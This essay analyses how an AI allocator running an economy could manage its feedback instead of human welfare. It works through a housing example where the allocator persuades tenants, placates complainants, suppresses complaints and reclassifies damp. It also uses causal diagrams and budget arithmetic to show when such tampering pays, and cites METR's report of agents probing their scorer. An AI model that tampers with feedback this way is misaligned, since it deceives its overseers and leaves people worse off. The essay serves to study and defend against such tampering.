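# How an AI that runs an economy could manage its feedback instead of human welfare

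## What it means for an AI to manage its feedback

An allocator is an AI system that decides who gets an economy's goods and services and where its investment goes. No country uses one to run its economy, but smaller systems already make some of the same decisions in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and several groups of researchers have sketched economies in which an advanced AI would do far more. The obvious judges of whether such a system does its job well are the people who live with the results. Their judgement reaches the allocator through the feedback channel, which consists of whom the operators ask, what they ask, how they count the answers and what they treat as success.

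An AI allocator can raise its score by improving people's lives, so that they report better lives. It can also manage its feedback, which means changing what people report without changing their lives. The second method may take far fewer resources. An AI can come to manage its feedback without anyone designing it to be malicious, because a wide enough search for ways to raise the score will find both methods.

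### Prices, wages and the power to leave

In a market economy, most feedback arrives without anyone asking for it. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the standard account of why that matters. Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be simple enough for a planner who had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences. No planner has that information, because resources serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know" (Hayek, reprinted in Watkins, *Friedrich von Hayek and the Price System*). Prices address this problem by summarising the information. When somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises and every other user has a reason to economise. Dourado explains in his summary of Hayek's essay that these users need to know that tin is scarcer, but not why.

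The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways an organisation finds out that it is failing. The first is exit, in which customers stop buying or members leave, revenue drops, and managers look for the fault. The second is voice, in which people complain to the managers or to anyone who will listen. Economists favour exit because it is impersonal. In a passage quoted in the First Things article *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman notes that a firm learns of its success or failure from statistics, without confrontation.

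Unlike a survey answer, exit also costs the firm money. Hirschman came to his theory through a case where that cost was missing. Nigeria's railways performed badly in competition with trucks, and the commercial shippers, who would have complained loudest, moved their cargo to the road. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers did not much mind, as The Conference Board recounts in *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. The shippers' departure was a clear signal, but it failed because it hurt nobody who could act on it.

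Wages carry the same kind of information from workers. An employer who treats people badly has to pay more or watch them quit. Both signals depend on people earning money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, puts US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and says labour's share of GDP has been around 60% for over a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee because she has money, which she gets mainly by doing work that others will pay for.

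### What happens when labour stops earning

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep an economy serving their needs. One is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotting, striking and buying according to one's values. The other is the dependence of firms and states on human work, which nobody has to organise and which is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI replaces human labour, they argue, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers. People then lose their income and their jobs at about the same time, and with them the ability to boycott and strike.

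Redistribution could partly fix this, since a basic income would give people money to spend or withhold. But the state would then be paying its citizens instead of taxing them. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their people. Such a country might keep holding elections whose results matter less and less.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether AI will substitute for nearly all human cognitive work. The labour share stayed stable through every earlier wave of machinery, which is some evidence against that premise, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, surveys the labour studies and cites one that associates exposure to AI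 with employment growth in Europe and another that finds losses across US commuting zones. The rentier comparison is based on real countries, but those states still needed human officials and soldiers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for its size.

Ruan adds that prices would be less informative even if everyone had money. An AI-made discovery may cost almost nothing to copy and be worth an enormous amount, while a monopolised input fetches a high price and makes people worse off. So a designer should keep prices as one partial signal among several. A more important weakness of purchases for an allocator is that the system that reads people's preferences can also shape them, and may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. The first theorem of welfare economics holds that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market leaves no way to make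 one person better off without making another worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes the people whose preferences define welfare are also the ones who choose. An AI that chooses for them, or arranges their options, can break that link. A companion paper on the second welfare theorem lists persuasion, manipulation and training among the ways an AI might alter people's preferences.

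### The case for asking people directly

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) would welcome a smaller role for prices. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that markets respond to ability to pay, which is very unequal, and to wants, which advertising shapes, when they ought to respond to needs. The old objection to planning was that no central body could do the computation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, might remove that constraint. O'Neill and colleagues imagine universal public services and an AI that sets out policy options within social and environmental limits. The public would deliberate on those options and decide by direct democracy.

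Related proposals are older and more modest. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) proposes planning basic goods and services directly in physical quantities, without aiming to replace the market. It notes that Soviet planners regarded planning from final demand (what consumers would end up using) as "bourgeois", and that the authorities never allowed it. Plans were instead based on steel and other industrial goods, which the paper suggests may have contributed to the grim state of consumer goods. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) envisions ecological planning based on a Europe-wide store of data on every product sold.

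This case deserves serious consideration, especially on distribution, because a person with no money sends no price signal but can be reached by a vote or a survey. Abundant computation answers only half of Hayek's argument, though. He also held that only people themselves know how much their various ends matter to them, and processing power can't supply that knowledge. Under the proposal, deliberation and voting have to supply it, so the proposal depends almost entirely on the feedback channel. The complaint about advertising applies here too, since if a company can shape what people buy, an allocator can presumably shape what they tell a survey. O'Neill and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. They prefer AI that works as a tool to AI that acts on its own, and they would leave the final choice with citizens. A system that only drafts the options has less room to manage its feedback, but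 it still decides which options people see.

### Surveys, votes and complaints

Surveys, votes and complaints are the channels that remain once purchases and wages carry less, and they fail in different ways.

A survey records how a chosen group of people answer fixed questions on a given date. Its great advantage is that the operators can sample people who would never write in. It misses anything nobody thought to ask about and anyone who does not reply. It also misses problems that people have grown used to. Someone who has lived in a cold flat for ten years may sincerely call it satisfactory.

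A vote records people's choices among options that somebody else wrote, and it counts each voter equally. Equal weight is the reason to hold a vote, but it is also the main limit on the information a vote provides, because a tenant who spent the winter without heating counts as much as a neighbour with a faint preference about parking. Votes also don't record people's reasons, are infrequent, and often combine several questions into one.

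A complaint is the most specific of the three, since it usually identifies a fault, a place and a date. But people complain only if they know that something is wrong, know where to write, expect it to help and do not fear the consequences, so the number of complaints depends on more than the number of faults. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled complaining as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and tested the model on tweets to major US airlines. Customers tweeted more when quality fell. In the model, customers also complain more readily in concentrated markets, so firms of equal quality may receive different numbers of complaints.

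An allocator with no competitors may not receive many complaints. Unlike an airline, which can lose fares, it loses only the points its scoring rule deducts. That makes it more like the Nigerian railways, and the scoring rule is itself part of the feedback channel.

### Tampering, and the four forms it takes

Reward is the number that an AI system learns or plans to increase. Reward tampering means raising that number by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. This definition follows *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes the reward the designers intended from the reward the system observes. The process typically includes a rule for computing reward, a way of collecting the information the rule uses, and perhaps a way for users to correct the rule. An agent can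 interfere with any of these. The paper reserves "feedback tampering" for influence on how people train or update the rule, and treats false inputs to the rule as a separate problem. For an allocator the two problems overlap, because one tenant's answer can count towards this quarter's score and also help to set next year's scoring rule. A broader definition suits this case, in which feedback tampering is reward tampering that works through the people or institutions whose judgement sets the reward.

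*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. Its designers train it to increase the satisfaction he reports. The assistant may learn to gradually turn him into a person who gives high ratings. His ratings would be sincere, even though the assistant served him no better than before.

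Everitt and colleagues also offer a usable test for tampering. Designers always assume that some conditions will hold, even if they don't write them down, and an agent tampers with its reward rule when it causes one of them to fail. For a feedback channel, these conditions include "tenants say what they think" and "the questions stay the same". The paper gives a separate, formal treatment of whether a given agent has any reason to tamper.

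An invented case shows the forms this can take. A city hands its housing repairs to an AI allocator, which has a fixed budget and repair crews to maintain 40,000 rented flats. Every quarter, the city scores the allocator on the average answer to a tenant survey and the number of open complaints. One winter, damp spreads through a block of 300 flats, and only a new roof would cure it.

- Persuasion changes what people believe or report about their situation without improving it. In the week before the survey, the allocator writes to the block to explain that damp comes from drying clothes indoors and that their building compares well with others. Ratings rise and the walls stay wet.
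- Placation quiets those who complain, or avoids work that draws complaints, while the underlying problem stays. The allocator offers each complainant a coat of paint and a small rent credit, and closes the ticket. It also puts off the roof, since months of scaffolding would bring complaints of their own.
- Suppression makes negative feedback harder, costlier or more dangerous to give. The complaint form grows from one page to six, and tenants discover that each complaint triggers an inspection of their tenancy.
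- Redesign of the channel changes the questions, categories, sample, staff or counting rules so that the same conditions score better. The allocator files damp under "condensation", a category that the complaint count leaves out, and moves the survey from January to July.

Each of these breaks a different assumption about feedback. After persuasion, tenants' answers no longer reflect the condition of their flats. After placation, a closed complaint no longer means a finished repair. After suppression, tenants can no longer safely mention a problem, and after redesign, this quarter's number no longer measures the same thing as last quarter's. Telling tenants that the new roof is finished would also raise the ratings, and there is nothing wrong with that if it is true.

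People often confuse tampering with having a poor measure. Suppose the survey has no question about loneliness, and the allocator closes the shared laundry rooms where tenants used to meet. This saves money, repairs improve, and the score goes up, but tenants are lonelier. The survey is a poor measure here, but every answer is honest and the allocator has not interfered with the feedback channel. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction. They exclude from reward tampering what they call gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward without influencing the process behind it.

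The remedies differ as well. A poor measure needs better questions, but these do little by themselves to stop tampering, because an allocator that can persuade tenants to change their answers about damp can do the same with questions about loneliness.

Placation can involve interfering with the feedback channel or something closer to gaming. Paying tenants to withdraw complaints interferes with the channel. Putting off work on the roof because scaffolding annoys people is closer to gaming, since the complaint count would have accurately reflected their annoyance. For practical purposes, both belong under one heading because in either case the city sees few complaints and wrongly concludes that the building is in order.

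### Christiano's argument that good work comes first

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives the best-known account of how a system might move from honest work to tampering. Its first part distinguishes goals whose success can be measured quickly from goals whose success can't. You can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many ways of persuading him and keeping those that work. Trial and error won't work if you want to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Christiano's other pairs include improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through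 many more strategies.

Law enforcement is one of his examples. It will drive down complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first this may be harmless, since solving crimes does both. Eventually it will improve the same numbers by creating a false sense of security, hiding failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Complaints fall in both periods, so no one could detect the change from the complaint count alone.

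Christiano expects that people will, for a while, recognise such problems, improve the measures and restrict manipulation. Eventually, he writes, fixing the problems becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand the work to systems that themselves work by trial and error towards something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

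Christiano offers no data for this argument. Its early steps are hard to dispute and familiar to anyone who has worked to a target. The conclusion depends on the word "eventually", and in particular on the claim that those who repair the measures must fall behind those who exploit them. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman doubts that such a halfway state would last. He thinks people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. Other commenters disagree about whether the public would catch crude tampering early. In a reply to Shulman, Christiano says his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also grants that the period he describes could be short, and says he chose it because it includes the last moments when anyone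 could still have acted.

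## Working out whether the AI gains by tampering

Christiano's argument is about AI systems in general, but someone who has to approve a feedback channel needs to know whether a particular allocator would gain by tampering with that channel. A causal diagram can show which kinds of tampering could raise the allocator's score. Some arithmetic can then show whether tampering would raise it more than honest work would, which the diagram can't.

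### Drawing the paths to the score

Influence diagrams began as a way to model people's decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to work out what an AI system has reason to observe or control. In a causal influence diagram, a square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for the quantity it tries to increase, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first node can affect the second.

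The housing allocator described earlier needs at least four nodes. The decision is everything the allocator does this quarter. The state is the condition of the flats, the report is what tenants say in surveys and complaints, and the score is the number that the city computes from those reports. The designer then goes through the actions open to the allocator and asks where the effects of each one enter the diagram. Mending a roof enters at the state. A letter about drying clothes indoors enters at the report, and so does a longer complaint form. Filing damp under "condensation" enters at the score. That gives three paths:

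- decision → state → report → score
- decision → report → score
- decision → score

Only the longest path passes through the flats. The two shorter ones can raise the score while the walls stay wet.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved the rule behind this test in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The rule considers both whether the agent can control the thing and whether doing so would help the agent.

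Their example is an algorithm that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to readers' interests. But posts also change readers' opinions, which affect what they click, so the algorithm can affect its reward by changing opinions. If emotional readers are easier to predict, it may get more clicks by choosing posts that make readers emotional. Controlling the opinions readers held beforehand would also be useful, but no post can change those, so the algorithm has no incentive to try. An allocator is in much the same position, except that its reward depends on survey answers instead of clicks.

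The rule covers only what helps the agent, so it misses side effects. When the allocator closed tenants' laundry rooms, it made the tenants lonely. A diagram would correctly show that the allocator had no incentive to make them lonely, because no arrow led from loneliness to the score.

Placation is easy to miss in a diagram this small. When the allocator paints over damp, it changes the state of the flat, so the diagram represents painting and a real repair by the same path. To separate them, the designer has to divide the state into conditions the city wants to improve, such as dry walls, and conditions that mostly affect whether people complain, such as fresh paint or scaffolding outside the window. The diagram then shows the shortcut, in which paint reduces complaints without making the walls any drier.

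A diagram that covers only one quarter would also miss later effects. Tenants' answers can shape next year's scoring rule, so one misleading letter may both raise this year's ratings and lead the city to give damp less weight. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw three time steps, which are enough to show delayed effects and few enough to keep the diagram readable.

### Changing the rule or changing the answers

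The two shortcuts match the distinction that Everitt and colleagues draw between tampering with the reward function, or scoring rule, and tampering with its inputs. In a simplified version of their notation:

score = R(report; r)

report = O(state; c)

Here r is the current scoring rule, and c is everything that affects how conditions in the flats turn into answers, from tenants' beliefs to the length of the form. An honest allocator raises the score by improving the state. Changing r is tampering with the function, and changing c may be tampering with the inputs.

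Some changes to c, the relationship between conditions and observations, are harmless. For example, a robot changes what its camera sees when it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as input tampering only when it pushes c outside the range that the designers intended. Someone has to write that range down, and a city might let the allocator tell tenants about finished repairs at any time but forbid it to discuss the causes of damp or compare buildings while a survey is open.

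The paper works through both problems in a grid game where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that set the reward for each object. It earns the most by making rocks count as much as diamonds and then collecting both. In another version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its own view. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. These are calculations of the best strategy, so they don't show how readily a trained agent would find it.

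Most complaints are inputs, since each one adds to a count. But the list of categories that decides which complaints count is part of the function, so an allocator that files complaints about damp under "condensation" tampers with the function without changing any complaint. Similarly, the answers to a survey are inputs, the wording of the questions is part of c, and each question's weight is part of r.

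Votes can be inputs to the scoring function or can change the function itself, depending on how the city uses them. If tenants vote on whether they approve of this year's maintenance, and the score is the share of approving votes, the votes are inputs. If they vote on priorities, such as heating before lifts, the result changes the function, so an allocator that sways the vote changes what it earns points for until the next one.

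Changing the scoring rule does longer-lasting damage than persuading tenants, because the allocator has to persuade tenants again before the next survey, while a changed rule keeps raising its score. But a rule is easier to inspect, because anyone with access can test it on any inputs. The city can run last winter's answers through this winter's rule and see whether the score moves. Persuasion is harder to check because the city can't rerun last winter with dry walls to find out what tenants would have said.

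Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent loses useful information by corrupting its observations if it shares them with its reward function, but not if it has separate observations of its own. This matters to anyone who plans to give an allocator its own sensors. A housing allocator that learns about leaks only from a tenant survey has some reason to keep the answers accurate. Once it has a damp meter in every flat, it can send its crews to the right places however misleading the survey becomes.

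### What a diagram cannot settle

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. If no path runs from the allocator's decision through the survey answers to the score, the allocator can't raise its score by changing those answers, however capable it is. If there is such a path, the allocator might gain. But an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another, and the actual effect may be zero, for example if every tenant throws the letter away.

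Everitt and colleagues distinguish a graph from a model in their 2019 paper. A graph might show that burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. A model adds probabilities to the graph, so it also gives the chance that each will set it off.

The proof that the allocator doesn't gain by tampering also depends on the diagram being complete, because a designer who leaves out an arrow assumes that one thing doesn't directly affect another. If the designer draws no arrow from the allocator to the firm that runs the survey, the designer assumes that the allocator doesn't supply the firm's offices, schedule its visits or repair its employees' homes. An allocator that runs much of an economy might do all of these.

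In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that diagrams work poorly when those relationships change over time. They add that many of them follow directly from how the designers build an agent and its objective. That helps less with an allocator, because so many of the causal links in its diagram run through people and institutions. A finding of "no path" therefore needs checking again whenever the allocator gets a new tool or responsibility.

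They also acknowledge that diagrams can't show which incentives are stronger. This is a serious gap for an allocator because it will nearly always have an honest path and at least one shortcut, and the important question is how much effort it puts into each.

### Splitting a budget of 100

Suppose an allocator has a budget of 100 units to divide between services, x, and influence over what people report, y. Services improve people's lives with diminishing returns, so that welfare is 4√x. The score counts this welfare, because people still notice how they live, and adds whatever the influence achieves:

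score = 4√x + k√y, where x + y = 100

The number k measures how much the allocator gets for its spending on influence. If k is 0, it spends everything on services, and both welfare and the score are 40.

For any other k, the allocator does best when the last unit of services adds as much to the score as the last unit of influence. Another unit of services adds about 2/√x, and another unit of influence adds about k/(2√y). Setting the two equal gives the best split:

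y/x = (k/4)²

| k | Services (x) | Influence (y) | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 94.1 | 5.9 | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 56.6 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 | 89.4 | 17.9 |

At k = 1, people lose about 3% of their welfare, which a city might never notice or mind. At k = 8, the allocator spends four-fifths of its budget on influence, its score more than doubles, and welfare falls by more than half.

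The score multiplied by welfare is 1,600 in every row, apart from rounding. So when k rises and nothing else changes, every improvement in the score comes with a matching loss of welfare. An official who sees only the score would think the allocator was getting better at its job.

The formula uses square roots for convenience, but they guarantee that the allocator tampers at least a little whenever k is above zero, because the first small amount of influence always gains it more than it gives up. A real channel may behave differently.

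### Why influence may get cheaper

A more capable allocator may have a higher k. Everitt and colleagues expect reward tampering to become more common as agents improve, for example by planning better and making better predictions in unfamiliar situations. Predicting how a tenant will respond to a particular letter is one such skill. Influence is also easier to repeat than repairs. Once the allocator has found wording that raises ratings in one block, it can send the same letter to 40,000 flats at almost no cost, while a new roof helps only one block.

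But greater capability also improves services. A better allocator may find leaks sooner or design cheaper roofs, which would raise the 4 in the formula along with the k. The budget split depends only on the ratio of these two numbers, so if both double, welfare doubles and the allocator still spends the same share on influence. The danger is that persuasion improves faster than service. This seems likely where services need materials, land and years of building, but it is less clear where the service is information, such as medical advice.

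Several things could keep k low. People are probably hard to persuade about what they experience every day, such as a wet wall, but easier to persuade about what they can't check, such as whether other cities do better. The city can forbid the allocator from contacting tenants around the time of a survey and have someone independent of it run the survey. It can also base part of the score on independent outcome measures and deduct points when it discovers tampering.

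Everitt and colleagues think a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences, so they would not rely on barriers alone. They propose designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, which in this example would mean that k is zero.

### Whether honest work is the cheaper route

Some allocators will find it easier to get a good score by providing good service than by tampering. Tenants with dry walls give high ratings without any persuasion, and the allocator has nothing to hide. A small change to the example shows when this is true.

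Suppose each unit of influence adds a fixed number of points, m, to the score. When the allocator spends its whole budget of 100 on services, the last unit spent adds about 0.2 points. If m is below 0.2, the allocator gets more points from services and spends nothing on influence, so the objection is correct.

Now suppose m is 0.3. The allocator scores highest by spending its first 44 units on services, because each of those adds more than 0.3 points, and the rest on influence. With a budget of 25, it would spend nothing on influence. With a budget of 100, it would spend 56 units on influence, which would raise its score from 40 to 43.3 and lower welfare from 40 to 26.7.

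An allocator can behave well while there is plenty of cheap good to do, then stop when there isn't. This agrees with Christiano's view that honest work comes first. It also makes a good record in a small pilot weak evidence of how the same system will behave with a larger budget. The allocator gives up 13 points of welfare to gain only 3 points of score.

### When people end up worse off than before

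An allocator that tampers might still serve people better than whatever they had before it, depending on what its score leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy for welfare does harm, starting from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, welfare depends on many features of the world, the proxy measures only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy for long enough drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because any unmeasured feature above that level uses resources that could go to something the proxy measures.

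In one of Neth's examples, welfare is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. The highest total people can reach is about 6.6. Maximising happiness alone leaves them with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for people who started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for people who started with 2 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested that harm follows from a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that nobody can go on trading one feature for another indefinitely without running out of resources or falling below any given level of welfare. Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It guarantees harm only if unmeasured features can fall far enough, and it rules out every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements:

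- Minimal Balance holds if every best affordable state has at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

A city can apply Actual Balance by checking each thing its survey leaves out. Suppose the survey has no question about fire safety. If no improvement in repairs or heating could make up for losing fire safety altogether, the condition holds, and an allocator that keeps maximising its survey score will eventually leave tenants worse off than they were. Neth is clear that this is a long-run result and gives no date, so a proxy can do a lot of good before it starts to do harm.

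Neth's model covers incomplete measures but not tampering. However, tampering can make a measure incomplete. If the allocator persuades tenants so thoroughly that their answers about damp no longer depend on the damp, damp becomes an unmeasured feature, even though the survey still has a question about it.

Neth also measures loss in two ways, against the best possible outcome and against the status quo. In the budget example, an allocator with k = 4 delivers 28.3 units of welfare, 11.7 less than an honest allocator would. But if the previous landlord was neglectful and delivered only 25, tenants are still 3.3 better off, and they remain better off than before until k reaches about 5. A tenant could reasonably accept an allocator that tampers on those terms. But k may rise, and the score will rise with it, so tenants couldn't tell from the score that they had become worse off than under the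 previous landlord.

### An AI that won votes without tampering

One experiment came fairly close to an allocator scored by votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI at DeepMind to share out money in ways that players would vote for.

Groups of four people played an online game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players. Each group played ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then voted on which should run the last few rounds. Each referee's chance of running those rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody gained by voting against their real preference.

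The researchers couldn't practically train the AI on live players, so they simulated players with neural networks that imitated how people had played in pilot games. A formula determined how the simulated players voted. It compared how much each referee had paid a player, relative to the coins the player started with, because this best predicted how real people voted.

New groups of people then compared the AI with other referees. The AI won 66.2% of votes against a referee that split the fund equally, and 60.8% against one that returned each player's own contribution plus its growth. The strongest alternative paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. The AI won 54.5% of votes against it overall, but there was no reliable difference when starting coins were most unequal. The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them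 for each vote they won. 63.3% of players preferred the AI to these human referees.

The AI had learned to reward poorer players who contributed a large fraction of their coins. It paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs. So it earned its votes by sharing real money in a way that people liked.

The AI also had little opportunity to win votes by other means. Its only output was four numbers, the fraction of the fund that each player received, so it couldn't persuade anyone with words. The researchers wrote the instructions, designed the ballot, chose the voters and counted the votes, so the AI couldn't suppress votes or change how they were collected. Placation is the least clear case. A referee could in principle have been stingy for most of the game and generous just before the vote, but this AI had no memory of earlier rounds, which would have made such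 a plan difficult. In a causal influence diagram of the training, every path from the AI's decision to its votes runs through the payouts, because the voting formula depended only on them.

Players could also protect themselves by withholding their coins. When the researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, it heavily favoured the three poorer players wherever starting coins were unequal. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group, including the poorer players, ended up with less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the original AI. The richer player's withdrawal was an example of what Hirschman called exit. It was possible because that player had coins the AI couldn't touch, whereas people who live on whatever an allocator gives them would have nothing to withhold.

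The experiment is good evidence that an AI can find popular and fairly even-handed policies when votes decide its score. It can't show what an AI would do if it could also write the announcements or choose the day of the vote, and a language model trained on votes has little except words to work with. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government" and see the method as a way to design policies that elected people would then carry out. A claim that an AI did well under a vote is hard to judge without a full list of the things it was able to do.

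### Whether a trained system pursues its score

The analysis so far treats the allocator as if it maximised its score, but a trained system need not do that. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, so an allocator that learned to mend roofs may keep mending them without pursuing the score itself.

But tampering can develop without any such interest. Suppose the city tries twenty versions of its allocator every quarter, keeps the one with the highest score, and makes small changes to it to produce the next twenty. One version happens to send its newsletter in the week before the survey and gets slightly higher ratings. The city keeps it, and some of its successors write warmer newsletters. After a few years, the surviving version is good at influencing the survey, though it may have no concept of a survey. Everitt and colleagues leave open what kind of agent could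 exploit the paths in their diagrams. They write that it might need advanced causal reasoning, but that "competence often precedes comprehension", an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Some systems appear to investigate how they are scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents in a real hacking incident seemed to act mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

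The objection still partly holds. Trial and error can only keep behaviour that some version of the system has tried, and it favours tampering only if the reward during training comes from a channel that the system can affect. Koster and colleagues' AI couldn't have learned to persuade people from simulated voters who responded only to payouts. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while acting in the same world that produces their rewards. They expect many of their results to apply to agents that learn from stored data, but leave the details to later work.

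A designer therefore needs to know whether the allocator keeps learning once it is in use. If it learned only in a simulator, it has had little chance to pick up tampering by trial and error, although it might still find a way to tamper if it can plan. If the city retrains it every quarter on live survey results, it gets a new chance to learn tampering each time.

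## Recognising persuasion

Persuasion needs less access than any other form of tampering. The allocator only has to send messages, which almost any system that serves the public will do, without controlling the survey, the complaint form or the counting rules. Persuasion is also the easiest form to mistake for good service, because tenants want to hear from their landlord and have a right to know what it is doing.

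### Four ways to raise a rating by talking

An allocator can raise its ratings by framing its results. If it handles 10,000 repairs a year and finishes 92% of them within a month, it can tell tenants that percentage or tell them that 800 households waited longer. Both statements are true, and an allocator that learns from ratings will settle on whichever one raises them. When framing raises the ratings, answers to broad questions such as "How well does the city look after your building?" improve, while answers to narrow ones such as "Is any wall damp today?" stay the same. If its newsletters report repair times in spring and costs in autumn, and the chosen figure is always the one that improved, the allocator is probably picking figures for their effect.

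The allocator can also lower expectations. For example, it might tell a tenant to expect a plumber in six weeks and send one after three. She is pleasantly surprised, although tenants waited three weeks last year too. To detect this, the city should compare promised dates with actual ones. A careful forecaster may build in some slack, but if the gap widens every quarter while waiting times stay the same, the allocator may be lowering expectations instead of improving repairs.

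Timing is easier to spot. Reassuring letters cluster in the weeks before a survey, and ratings collected just after a mailing are higher than ratings collected a month later. A city can see this second sign if it surveys a few tenants every week instead of all of them in the same week.

Finally, the allocator can tailor its messages to the people who are most easily persuaded. This may hardly affect the average rating. If 2% of the 40,000 households are very persuadable, and the allocator raises each of those 800 households' ratings from 4 to 9, the city-wide average rises by only 0.1. But only a minority of households complain. If the same 800 wrote half of last year's complaints, persuading them could halve the count. The sign of this tailoring is that tenants with equally damp flats receive different letters, and that ratings rise most among people who share some trait unrelated to repairs,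 such as living alone.

All of these patterns have innocent explanations. Broad ratings might rise, for example, because the repair crews became more polite. The city can get much firmer evidence by withholding the messages from a randomly chosen holdout group and comparing that group's answers with everyone else's.

### How far an AI can move opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that measured how persuasive current systems are. In the main design, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

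The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy, as their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were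 false.

So a city could reduce its allocator's influence by limiting how much the allocator writes. That wouldn't remove the influence, because the slowed-down AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is the best available evidence on whether timing matters. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month over the median gap of ten months, a message sent three months before a survey would keep a little over half its strength. Two measurements can't show whether the fading was steady, and opinions may drift back faster at first. In either case, an allocator would gain by writing to people shortly before each survey.

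Persuasion also changed what people did with their money. In another of the experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These experiments are strong evidence about what AI can do in a conversation and weaker evidence about an allocator. The participants were volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, longer than people spend on a housing newsletter. They discussed national policies, and nobody tried to change their beliefs about their own living conditions, such as whether their flat was cold. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI to persuade, so their results don't show whether a system would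 try to persuade people without being told to.

### What models learn from an audience's approval

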